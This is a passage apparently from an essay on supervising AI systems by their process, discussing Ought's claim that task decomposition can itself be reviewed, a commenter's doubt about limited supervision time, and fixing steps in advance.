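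Ought's post gives a partial reply, that dividing up a task is itself a task people can supervise. A reviewer could judge the list of subquestions before any had an answer. But that judgment may also be too hard to make in one step, and dividing it further creates more choices to review. A commenter on the post raised a related doubt, that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome than on complex modular processes.

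People can sometimes supervise many choices at once by fixing some of the steps in advance, as with the handmade tax rules. The shop could do the same with its refund rule. Researchers studying how immigration affects support for the welfare state would first have to agree on which analyses to allow.
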